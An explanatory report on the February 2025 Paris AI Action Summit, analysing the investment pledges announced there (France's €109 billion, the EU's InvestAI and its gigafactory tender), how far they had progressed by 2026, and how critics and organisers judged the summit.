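# Initiatives and investment pledges announced at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

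## What was announced in Paris, and how observers judged the summit

The AI Action Summit was an international conference on artificial intelligence (AI) held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted it and co-chaired it with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It was the third in a series that Britain began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park with a small gathering on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

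Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100 people, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The focus also shifted from managing risk towards investment, adoption and uses of AI in the public interest. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a notice from the month before, had listed three official objectives, none of them investment: wide access to safe and independent AI, less harm to the environment, and effective global governance.

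Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who led the summit's organisation, had explained the change of method in a podcast interview on Audioboom. She said the earlier summits had done well at bringing people together and agreeing voluntary commitments, but at some point governments had to stop adding commitments and "move to concrete actions". It is fair to judge the summit by that standard because its own organiser set it.

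### The promises and their sizes

Macron announced the first large sum when he told investors and executives that French and foreign private companies had "confirmed" €109 billion of investment in France (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). A day later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI, a plan with a larger total. The other initiatives were much smaller. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* gives sums for two of them, and the digital-rights group Access Now pointed out in *AI Action Summit* that a third had no money at all.

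| Announcement | Who stood behind it | Size when announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in France, mostly data centres and computing | Private companies and investors | €109 billion | Macron |
| InvestAI, the Commission's investment plan | European Commission (€50 billion) and a private group of over 60 companies and investors (€150 billion) | €200 billion | CSIS |
| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | Governments, philanthropies and companies | $400 million | eWeek |
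| ROOST, a nonprofit for open-source online-safety tools | Technology companies and philanthropies | Over $27 million | eWeek |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | France and partners | No financial commitment | Access Now |

The summit also brought several smaller announcements. More than 70 employers signed a pledge on AI at work, as the international union federation UNI reported in *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The Paris Peace Forum (2025) and the organisation everyone.ai started a coalition to write guidelines for AI systems that affect children. Participants issued a declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, along with plans for an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI and work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a framework for AI developers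 to report on their own safety practices. The framework drew little notice at the time, but it is relevant to the later complaint that the summit did nothing for safety.

Press reports soon combined the large totals. Silicon Republic's *Key takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (2025) did this with the French and European figures, and described the companies' €150 billion as "already mobilised", although the companies had only pledged it. In EU usage, a plan to "mobilise" a sum counts private money that officials hope to attract as well as money they will spend themselves, so readers can tell very little from the word about how close the money is to being spent.

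### From a pledge to a working result

A pledge is a public statement of intent to spend or act, with or without a contract. Several stages separate the announcement from the finished project, and they are easiest to follow for a data centre.

The developer starts with a stated intention, when an executive or a president names a sum, and can back out with little consequence beyond embarrassment. The next stage is a signed agreement, perhaps with a landowner, an electricity supplier or a government. Some agreements bind the parties to pay, while others are memorandums that either side can drop. The third stage is a secured site or secured funding, which means that the developer holds the land, the permits and a grid connection, or that lenders and shareholders have committed the capital. The developer then spends money on construction crews and chips. The last stage is a working building in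 which computers run for paying customers.

A nonprofit goes through the same stages on a smaller scale. Donors promise money, sign agreements and transfer the funds, and staff then spend them to build a tool that other organisations use. A coalition with no budget skips most of the middle stages, and its results can be judged only by whether its members changed what they do.

Projects can stall at any stage, and a large total usually mixes projects at different stages. In his speech, for example, Macron described the money as "confirmed" but the 35 data centre sites as "identified" by the government, which is some way short of a developer holding a permit. He also said that Peugeot and Citroën had finalised an agreement with the French AI company Mistral that day, so that deal had reached the second stage before the summit ended.

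### A missed chance on safety?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), he thanked the French government and asked for more focus and urgency on democracies' lead in AI, the technology's risks and the coming economic transition. His complaint is about pace, because summits are held about once a year. If AI systems improve greatly between them, governments that spend a meeting on other business lose time they cannot easily make up.

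A week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and over a hundred contributors had published the first International AI Safety Report, which gave governments material to work with. CSIS found that many of the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul had carried them out, but they showed new products in Paris and none presented its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries to reject the leaders' final text, which it found too vague. The political scientist Rob Reich, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), wrote that safety had become an afterthought just as the heads of the leading laboratories were predicting radically transformative AI.

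Sceptics often reply that safety warnings protect the companies that issue them, because strict rules keep smaller rivals out. Reich thought the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, disproved this. It does so only in part, because it shows that the warnings had failed to keep competitors out, but not why anyone gave them.

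A better reply came from people who cared about governance but disliked the older agenda. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but judged the meeting a missed opportunity for global rules. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, found serious work on present-day harms at the side events. Those events had no power to commit states to anything. The two camps disagreed about which dangers mattered most, but neither could point to much that governments had agreed to do about any of them.

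Macron's later conduct lends the safety critics some support. On 9 November 2026, he brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the risks of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, quotes him on "real risks to our collective security". In the meeting's declaration, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and build mechanisms for shutting down their models. The signatories credit earlier work, including the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process, which led to the OECD's reporting framework, but do not mention the February 2025 summit. The French safety group CeSIA said the new declaration also lacked teeth.

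### An investment fair, and who had a seat at it

In his speech of 10 February, Macron came close to calling the summit a sales event. He talked at length about French talent, land and nuclear electricity, promised investors faster permits, and told them that choosing France and Europe for AI was "exactly what this summit is about". He did not name any of the new nonprofits or coalitions. Bouverot had already spoken in the Audioboom interview of foreign interest in something like Choose France, the government's annual event for announcing foreign investment. The Atlantic Council's research lab, DFRLab, argued in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that hosting brings prestige, but that direct engagement with the people affected would have been more constructive.

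Courting investors can be defended as serving a public purpose, because a country without computing capacity has less say over how others build and run AI. Whether it did so here depends on what the investors then built. Macron also called the summit a wake-up call for European strategy, and he left regulation and the public interest to the heads of government on the second day. France was still courting investors in June 2026, when it hosted the G7. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the country's AI offer as resting on "other people's billions".

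Civil society groups objected to industry's prominence at the summit. Access Now wrote that the organisers had given technology firms the platform and left campaigners little meaningful role. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, regretted that industry's needs had come before the public interest, and ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* criticises lip service to rights amid "a flurry of investment announcements". CSIS similarly described investors and companies looking for business while everyone else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

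These groups campaign for regulation, but they found some good in a summit that courted investors. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, thought the hosts had missed the chance to offer an alternative to Big Tech's story about AI, but granted that AI's environmental impact had become a lasting issue in international politics. The trade unions got something more tangible. It is still a promise, but it is specific enough for a union to cite to an employer. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), employers undertook to involve workers' representatives in decisions on adopting and assessing AI systems, including through collective bargaining.

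### The organisers' case

The organisers thought the Paris summit had opened a closed group to more participants and given it practical work. More than 800 people from governments, companies, research and NGOs had worked in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, and India's role as co-chair led to it hosting its own summit. A commentary on eTrade for all, a United Nations-backed site on digital trade, called Paris a success for turning the debate towards innovation and the public good. Despite the criticism, Reich singled out ROOST as the summit's bright spot because it combined openness with safety.

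The claim of wider participation is true of attendance but less true of influence. The Latin American group Derechos Digitales, quoted in TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*, observed that most representatives came from Europe and North America and that powerful technology companies dominated the discussions. The large number of governments also made agreement harder to reach, and some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

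Three of the smaller initiatives may not pass Bouverot's own test of concrete action. The Coalition for Sustainable AI is non-binding, the employers' pledge is voluntary, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, calls the network of observatories on work "a voluntary platform". These look much like the commitments that Bouverot wanted to leave behind, but on new subjects. ROOST is better placed to pass because it had money and a product to make.

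### The view from Delhi, a year later

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and most observers concluded that Paris had set the pattern. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argued that both hosts had run their summits as trade events, aimed above all at attracting private investment in domestic AI. Sinha heads EDRi, so this view is not wholly independent of the 2025 criticism. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gives the investment total for Delhi as $200 billion. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also saw Delhi as continuing the French move away from governance and towards national champions.

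In a keynote in Delhi, Bouverot argued that the Paris projects were still active. According to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), the envoy said that France and India were co-chairing a working group of the sustainability coalition and launching a competition for more resilient AI. This is evidence of activity, but it comes from the person with the most reason to present the projects well.

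Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) was milder than the critics. It called the Delhi summit more of a trade show than a policy conference, but found that work on testing and standards had continued, including a second version of the reporting framework from Paris. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, concluded that the Bletchley Park summit, despite being exclusive, had come closest to concrete government commitments with real demands on technology companies. If so, the summits' commitments became weaker as participation grew.

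Much of this argument depends on things that nobody could know in February 2025: whether the money was new or came from plans that companies already had, whether the data centres, gigafactories (very large AI data centres with EU backing) and safety tools would be built, and whether any of it would serve safety or the public interest as well as the firms and governments that announced it.

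## The €109 billion of investment pledged for France

Macron had already given the figure of €109 billion on television on 9 February 2025, the evening before his speech to investors. He spoke of investment "over the next few years", according to Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* (2025). BeBeez, a news site on private finance, put the period at five years. The total combines the plans of companies and funds, most of them foreign, and the terms of these plans differed considerably.

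### Who promised what

On the day of the speech, Stargardter compiled a list of pledges for the news agency Reuters, using amounts from the Élysée (the French president's office) and the companies. The largest projects are data centres, whose size developers measure by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

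| Investor | Amount | Terms in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | A range, for a campus of up to 1 GW |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion | A company plan |
| Fluidstack, an AI cloud company founded in London | €10 billion | A memorandum, covering a first phase |
| Digital Realty, a US data centre landlord | Up to €6 billion | A maximum |
| Apollo, a US asset manager | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | A first tranche for AI-related energy projects |
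| Amazon | Over €1.2 billion, within a €6 billion plan to 2031 | Pledged at Choose France in May 2024 |
| Equinix, a US data centre company | €630 million | Part of a €750 million pledge |
| Mistral | No figure | A plan for a supercomputer |

The Emirati entry is the largest and the vaguest. The French presidency announced a campus of up to one gigawatt, "which represents investments of 30 to 50 billion euros", according to Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). That range reads like a cost estimate for a campus of the maximum size. Apollo's entry does not mention France. Brookfield was more specific than the Emirates, planning to put up to €15 billion of its money into data centres through its subsidiary Data4, according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*.

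The list adds up to about €73 billion with the lower figures for the Emirates and Amazon, and about €97 billion with the higher ones. Stargardter listed only some of the pledges, however. Capacity Media also included €3 billion from the French telecoms group Iliad, and Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, listed more than €5 billion from the American warehouse owner Prologis. These two bring the range to roughly €81–105 billion. At the top of that range, Mistral's promise to invest "billions of euros" in its own data centre, which BeBeez reported, could account for much of the remainder. At the bottom, other pledges would have to supply another €28 billion. The Élysée therefore probably counted the Emirati money at or near its maximum, in which case a single investor accounts for almost half of the €109 billion.

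Amazon's investment is the only clear case of an earlier pledge being counted again, and it makes up between 1% and 6% of the total. Among the known pledges, repeated announcements are therefore a smaller weakness than the Fluidstack memorandum and the amounts given as ranges or maximums.

### "The same ratio" as Stargate

In the television interview, Macron called the sum "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House in January. He added, "It's the same ratio," but did not say what he was measuring the two sums against.

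At the exchange rate of the time, €109 billion was $112 billion, or 22% of Stargate. France has about 68 million people and the United States about 340 million, so a share proportional to population would be 20%, and the claim holds on that measure. France's GDP is about a tenth of America's, so a share proportional to economic output would have been about $50 billion, less than half the amount pledged.

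But the comparison with Stargate is between all the investment pledged for France and a single American project. The largest US cloud companies spent over $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024 alone, according to the Groupe d’études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025). The Emirati fund MGX backed both Stargate and the French campus.

The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank, wanted France to have at least a tenth of the 56 GW of power that American data centres were projected to have for AI by 2028, in line with the relative size of the French economy. That would be 5–6 GW. Equipping one gigawatt with Nvidia's newest chips would cost an estimated €40–50 billion. The think tank put the total cost at €200–250 billion in its paper's summary and €250–300 billion in the body. On these estimates, the €109 billion pledged would cover about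 half the cost at best, enough for between 2 and 3 GW.

Both assumptions are debatable. The think tank priced the previous generation of chips at €15–23 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the same 5–6 GW would cost €75–138 billion and the French pledges might be enough, although older chips do less work for the same electricity. The target is also a political choice. A country whose firms rent computing power abroad may need less of it at home, but it would then depend on other countries, which the think tank wanted to avoid.

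### What "secured" meant

On 30 January 2026, the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, gathered data centre developers at the finance ministry. The ministry counted 63 sites suitable for data centres in its press release, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (French government, 2026), up from the 35 Macron had mentioned. Developers had secured 26 of the sites and 5.8 GW of power, about a fifth of the 28.6 GW they were looking for in total.

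The ministry used "secured" to mean that a developer had a site and that commitments existed to connect it to the grid. This is real progress, because many data centre projects stall over land or electricity, but a developer could meet this definition without having raised the money, ordered chips or started construction. The figures also include projects from the two Choose France events of 2025, so they cannot show how much of the summit's own total had moved forward. The ministry added that over 75% of 13 developers had secured a site or were in the process of doing so, but this figure does not separate the two groups.

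The newspaper La Tribune found that the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion within ten months, according to Lahaye (2026) in *Big Tech, operators, investment funds, suppliers*, written for the French corporate watchdog Observatoire des multinationales. Lahaye does not explain what La Tribune counted. A lower figure of about €67 billion, attributed to the finance ministry, also circulated. If both counts used the ministry's definition of "secured", they are the total announced values of projects that had found a site, and either could fall if a developer pulled out.

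By July 2026 a National Assembly inquiry put the grid capacity reserved for data centres at nearly 15 GW, equal to 24% of France's installed nuclear capacity, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. That figure covers reservations across the whole industry, so it does not show growth in the secured 5.8 GW. Developers may never use much of the reserved capacity. Lahaye cites a forecast by the grid operator RTE that data centres will take 4% of French electricity consumption by 2035, an average draw of perhaps 2 to 3 GW. Either that forecast is out of date or RTE expects much of the reserved capacity to go unused.

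The other difficulty is how long data centres take to set up. In early 2025 the Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated that it took at least five years in France, because of paperwork and waits for a connection. Parliament responded in April 2026 with a law that lets the state treat data centres as projects of major national interest. According to Lahaye, this allows developers to bypass existing environmental and planning rules. Two months later, officials and investors were still warning about grid limits and approvals (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*).

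### Fouju and the Emirati campus

The Emirati pledge became a project called Campus IA at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. MGX is building it with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia. The backers put its cost at €50 billion, the top of the original range, and plan to complete the first phase in 2028.

The regional environmental authority, which gives an opinion on large projects before the state decides on them, called the scale of the campus "extraordinary". It estimated that the 11 planned buildings, each 20 metres high, would need about 850 MW, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, a June 2026 report from the village by the news agency AFP. The opponents' petition on GreenVoice, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, cites 1,400 MW, and Lahaye gives the same figure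 as the eventual capacity. The lower figure may be expected consumption and the higher one the maximum the site could draw, but both are large for a single rural site.

Residents told AFP that they feared years of construction work, damage to the environment and new housing in a place they had chosen for its quiet. About 100 people held a protest picnic at the end of May. Jean-François Dupont, head of the local environmental group FNE 77, accepts that France needs data centres, "but not monsters like this one". He pointed to the pollution from 613 backup generators, which operators must test regularly even if the power never fails. He also feared that the 680 cooling units could release "forever chemicals" and that the site would heat the surrounding area in summer.

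In response, the backers promise 300 to 500 jobs. Mayor Jonathan Wochenmayer expects millions of euros in tax revenue each year for a village whose annual budget is €650,000, and talks of new pavements, a renovated school and home help. He also argued that the site is 2.8 kilometres from the village and that other proposals for the land would have brought more traffic. He acknowledged that there is no plan to reuse all of the site's heat.

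The tax argument is strong for Fouju itself. The jobs argument is weaker, because the full €50 billion would amount to at least €100 million per job. Neither reply addresses the generators. FNE 77 did not deny that the revenue would be significant, but thought the planning documents understated the disruption that would come with it.

Opponents had also filed six legal challenges by October 2026, according to Blot in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. The progress of construction is less clear. In its Choose France (2026) press kit of 1 June 2026, the government described the campus as under construction, but AFP still called it a planned facility four days later. Early groundwork would fit both descriptions.

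### Fluidstack leaves, and Mistral borrows

Fluidstack's supercomputer was among the summit's most prominent projects. "This €10 billion agreement with Fluidstack embodies my ambition," Macron said in the company's announcement on Business Wire. Two French ministers signed the memorandum with Fluidstack's president, César Maklary. The company planned to open the first phase in 2026 and to expand beyond 1 GW by 2028. It did not yet have the €10 billion, but its financial partners had shown "strong interest", according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

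Local authorities chose Fluidstack for a site at Bosquel, in northern France. In January 2026 the government still listed Bosquel among five "fast track" sites, where a developer could get more than 700 MW within three to four years. Less than two months later, Fluidstack had dropped Bosquel to concentrate on several larger contracts it had won in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). The authorities reopened the site to other bidders.

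Fluidstack also left a separate project south of Paris. Mistral had announced plans in February 2025 for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The French company Eclairion was to build it, and Fluidstack was to help install the computers. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for the data centre (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Bpifrance and six commercial banks provided the loan.

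The debt relates to Mistral's own announcement, which Reuters listed without a figure, and not to Fluidstack's €10 billion. Mistral's site is also much smaller, with 44 MW of computing power once the chips are installed, compared with the gigawatt Fluidstack planned. But Mistral's project got further. It had a builder, a named purchase and lenders who had agreed to finance it, while Fluidstack's project, which the president had endorsed, never progressed beyond a memorandum and a site.

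Bosquel found a new investor on 1 June 2026, when the Japanese group SoftBank included it in a plan for three data centres in northern France with a total capacity of 3.1 GW by 2031. This supports the government's method of finding land and grid capacity first, since both kept their value after the developer left. However, the supercomputer originally planned there was due to start work in 2026, and SoftBank's plan runs to 2031.

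### The new pledges of 2026

SoftBank's pledge counts toward a separate total, the €93 billion for 71 projects across all industries that the government announced at Choose France in June 2026. SoftBank alone pledged up to €75 billion for 5 GW, including €45 billion for the three northern sites. The Dutch cloud company Nebius pledged more than €8 billion for a former tyre factory in Béthune, and MGX and Bpifrance announced a second campus costing about €7.5 billion.

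Brookfield raised its February 2025 pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion, so only €10 billion was new. It now had two locations, an AI site near Cambrai and another at Escaudain, one of the five fast-track sites. The press kit still describes the Escaudain project as yet to be launched. Data4 also has a 12-year contract for nuclear electricity, according to Lahaye. Brookfield has therefore got much further than Fluidstack ever did, though most of the construction remains to be done.

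The new total has the same weakness as the old one. Chang reported more than €110 billion for AI and data centres alone, which exceeds the official figure for all industries. The sum is about €110 billion if SoftBank, Brookfield, Nebius, MGX and two smaller data centre developers spend the most they mentioned, but about €80 billion if SoftBank spends only its first €45 billion. The government seems to have used the more cautious figure this time.

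Adding the yearly totals would count some money more than once. Three months after the summit, €40.8 billion was announced at Choose France 2025, and the map of earlier editions in the 2026 press kit includes Brookfield, Digital Realty, Prologis and MGX, all of them investors in the February total. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026), the government presented 273 projects worth €42.5 billion at the French edition of Choose France on 23 November 2026, but only 81 of them, worth €14.9 billion, were new. The largest data centre project was a €3 billion joint venture between the telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison, which aims for 400 MW.

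### Whose computers?

Le Hénanff called the progress of January 2026 a victory for France's "digital sovereignty", or control over the technology it depends on. However, over 90% of the electrical power reserved for French data centre projects was for companies from outside Europe, according to a figure from the parliamentary inquiry that Kloetzli (2026) reported in *Data centers en France* for the environmental news site Bon Pote.

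Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a similar complaint to the G7 leaders in June 2026. He argued that France's cheap nuclear power was a strategic asset that the country risked handing to American technology companies, according to Stan (2026), in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*. Mensch has an interest in the matter, since Mistral competes with those companies for electricity, but his point still bears on the public case for the €109 billion. Data centres in France bring tax revenue and construction work whoever owns them, but they give France more say over AI only if French or European users can count on access to them. American law can also oblige US companies to hand over data that they store in France.

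Some politicians on the left want a moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres, which would require them to define the term. The Fouju data centre would be hard to classify because its backers include Mistral and a French state bank, but it also depends on an Emirati fund for €30–50 billion and has an American chipmaker as a partner.

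## InvestAI, the European Commission's €200 billion plan

InvestAI is the European Commission's plan to raise €200 billion for AI across the EU. Ursula von der Leyen presented it on the second day of the Paris summit. Its core project is a set of AI gigafactories, data centres several times larger than the AI factories the EU is building around its public supercomputers. Most of the money was to come from private investors, as in France, but the Commission also promised public money. It said the gigafactories would be open to companies of every size.

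According to *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, business had pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion, and the EU could "top up by EUR 50 billion".

### The investors' €150 billion

The larger part came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which the American venture capital firm General Catalyst coordinates. More than 60 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, belonged to the initiative at its launch and wanted faster adoption of AI and simpler regulation. But the money was to come from a separate group of more than 20 investment firms, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT and Warburg Pincus. Press reports confused the two groups. *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost* (Foo, 2025), a Reuters report, attributed the pledges to industrial companies such as Airbus and Siemens.

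The investors had "earmarked" the €150 billion, according to the launch statement, which appeared as Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*. However, the firms only "stand ready" to spend the money over five years, when Europe succeeds in creating a "competition-driven AI framework" with viable investment opportunities. The sum includes "previously raised funds" as well as new capital, and it can go to AI companies, businesses that use AI, data centres or energy. The statement gives no amount for any single firm. Because the pledge was only a stated intention, an investor could spend nothing, or count a deal it would have made anyway, without breaking a promise. General Catalyst's own announcement, *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025), contains policy demands but no spending commitment.

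*From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a report for the digital-policy think tank Open Future, argues that the firms pledging €150 billion made the money conditional on deregulation. It cites a request for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The launch statement supports the general claim, but the request for a pause comes from a separate open letter on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website, and that letter does not mention the €150 billion. The Commission has since proposed extending some of the Act's deadlines and narrowing some of its rules, which would give the investors part of what they wanted.

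Nobody has published an account of what the investors have spent in return. In 2025, *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that Commission officials declined to discuss progress in lining up contributors and that a spokeswoman for the Champions repeated that the investors "stand ready". By mid-2026 the Champions initiative had grown to over 110 organisations, but Warso and Keseru still found no details of how the capital would be distributed.

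Spread evenly over five years, the €150 billion pledge comes to €30 billion a year. Venture capital funding for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, according to Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026). The 2025 total is about half the yearly rate of the pledge, even though it covers all venture investors and not only the 20 or so that made the pledge. This does not prove a shortfall, because venture figures exclude most spending on data centres and energy. S&P Global (2026) counted only $6.8 billion of investment in local AI companies by EU-based private equity and venture firms in 2025, up 83% from the year before, but this excludes American firms such as Blackstone and KKR.

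Growth in investment would not show that the pledge had caused it. In *Private Investors*, Zuzanna Warso asks whether the capital was coming anyway, given the talent in Europe and the high prices of American AI companies. She cites an OECD estimate of €257 billion for all AI investment in the EU in 2023, public and private. An extra €30 billion a year would be about 12% of that, and investors could reach much of the increase by relabelling their normal business. It is unclear, for example, whether ASML's reported €1.3 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025 counts towards the pledge. Both companies belong to the Champions, but ASML is not among the investors named at the launch, and there is no public rule for what counts.

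### The Commission's €50 billion

Reuters reported in February 2025 that the EU would "provide 50 billion euros" of its own funds. The European Commission was more guarded in its announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), which stated that the initial money would come from existing programmes. The Commission named Horizon Europe, which funds research; the Digital Europe Programme; and InvestEU, a guarantee from the EU budget that lets the European Investment Bank (EIB) and other lenders take on more risk. Member states could add money from their share of the EU's regional funds.

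The Commission did not give an amount for any of these sources. The only large item it described was a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. Even if the whole fund came out of the €50 billion, €30 billion would have no stated use.

The fund was to be "layered", with shares that carried different levels of risk and return. In such funds, the public investor typically holds the shares that lose money first. If the EU held €20 of these shares in a €100 fund, the other investors would lose nothing until losses passed €20. With this protection, a small amount of public money can attract a larger amount of private money.

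The fund was to pay for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, around four times as many as the AI factories then being set up. Companies and scientists would use them to train very large models. Von der Leyen compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where researchers from many countries share the world's largest particle accelerator. The comparison fits the aim of shared access better than the financing, because governments fund CERN without expecting a profit, while private investors in a gigafactory need paying customers.

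### From a fund to a purchase contract

In 2025, the Commission asked companies whether they were interested in building gigafactories. By its own count, it received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states. Von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming". The planned number of sites rose from four to as many as five, and then to seven because of the strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. However, an expression of interest does not oblige a company to bid.

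The fund made less progress. In December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the EIB and its sister institution, the European Investment Fund, on financing the gigafactories, but the memorandum set no concrete contributions. Warso and Keseru found that in April 2026, 14 months after the summit, officials were still finalising the structure of the fund, which had raised no private capital.

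In January 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, which put gigafactories within the remit of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the joint body of the EU and participating states that buys supercomputing capacity. The regulation allowed public bodies either to help pay for the computing infrastructure or to commit to buying computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU chose the purchase commitment when it opened the tender on 30 July 2026, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

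This choice moves much of the early risk to the private side. The winning companies must finance the site, the building, the chips and the running costs themselves. They have up to 18 months after signing to open the gigafactory. Public payments start only when it opens and continue for five years, so the public buyers will not have paid to build a gigafactory that never opens. The drawback is that the companies must raise all the money in advance. EuroHPC JU expects lenders to be more willing because it will be an anchor customer, a buyer that commits early to a large share of the output.

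### What the public buyers have promised

The EU can buy computing time from each gigafactory worth at most 17% of the cost of its computing infrastructure, excluding the building and running costs. The participating states must at least match the EU's share. For a gigafactory with €3 billion of computing infrastructure, the EU's limit would be €510 million. If the EU bought that much, it and the states would together buy at least €1.02 billion of computing time, or 34% of the infrastructure cost. The operator would have to find other customers to cover the rest, as well as the building, electricity and staff.

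There are also fixed ceilings, which depend on the size of the project. The tender has two categories, or lots, and each project would grow in two phases. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets these terms:

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
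| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The €510 million in the example is just above the €500 million ceiling for a Lot 1 project, so only a Lot 2 project could receive it, and only over both phases.

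The EU has €1 billion available under its current budget for the first phase, which covers four projects at €100 million each and three at €200 million each. The second phase would cost up to another €4 billion and depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. The contracts commit the EU only to the first phase.

News coverage often used the €10 billion figure, which adds both phases together and doubles the result to include the states' share. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* for the Associated Press, wrote that the EU "is offering 10 billion euros". Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that only about €1 billion was committed. With the states' minimum contribution, the firm public money comes to €2 billion, or about 7% of the €30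 billion that the Commission hopes the gigafactories will attract. The EU's own €1 billion is 2% of the €50 billion von der Leyen announced in Paris.

Regulation 2026/150 caps the EU's total contribution to EuroHPC JU at €4.12 billion. That total includes funding for ordinary supercomputers, so it is not a budget for gigafactories alone.

Without the second phase, four of the seven gigafactories may be hardly larger than the best AI factory the EU already has. EuroHPC JU measures their size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A Lot 1 gigafactory needs only 25,000 of these equivalents to open, and JUPITER in Germany, EuroHPC JU's benchmark for the most powerful existing AI factory, has about 24,000. The public funding committed so far pays for time on the gigafactories. Operators could still expand them with private money, and bidders must submit a binding plan to reach full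 size.

The full-size targets are also less impressive than they sound because they count H100 equivalents, not physical chips. A newer chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two, so an operator could reach 100,000 with 50,000 of them. At their minimum full size, the seven gigafactories together would need 930 MW of power, not much more than the estimated 850 MW for the Fouju campus alone.

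### Three postponements and no winner yet

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the deadline moved to 3 December because no offers had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

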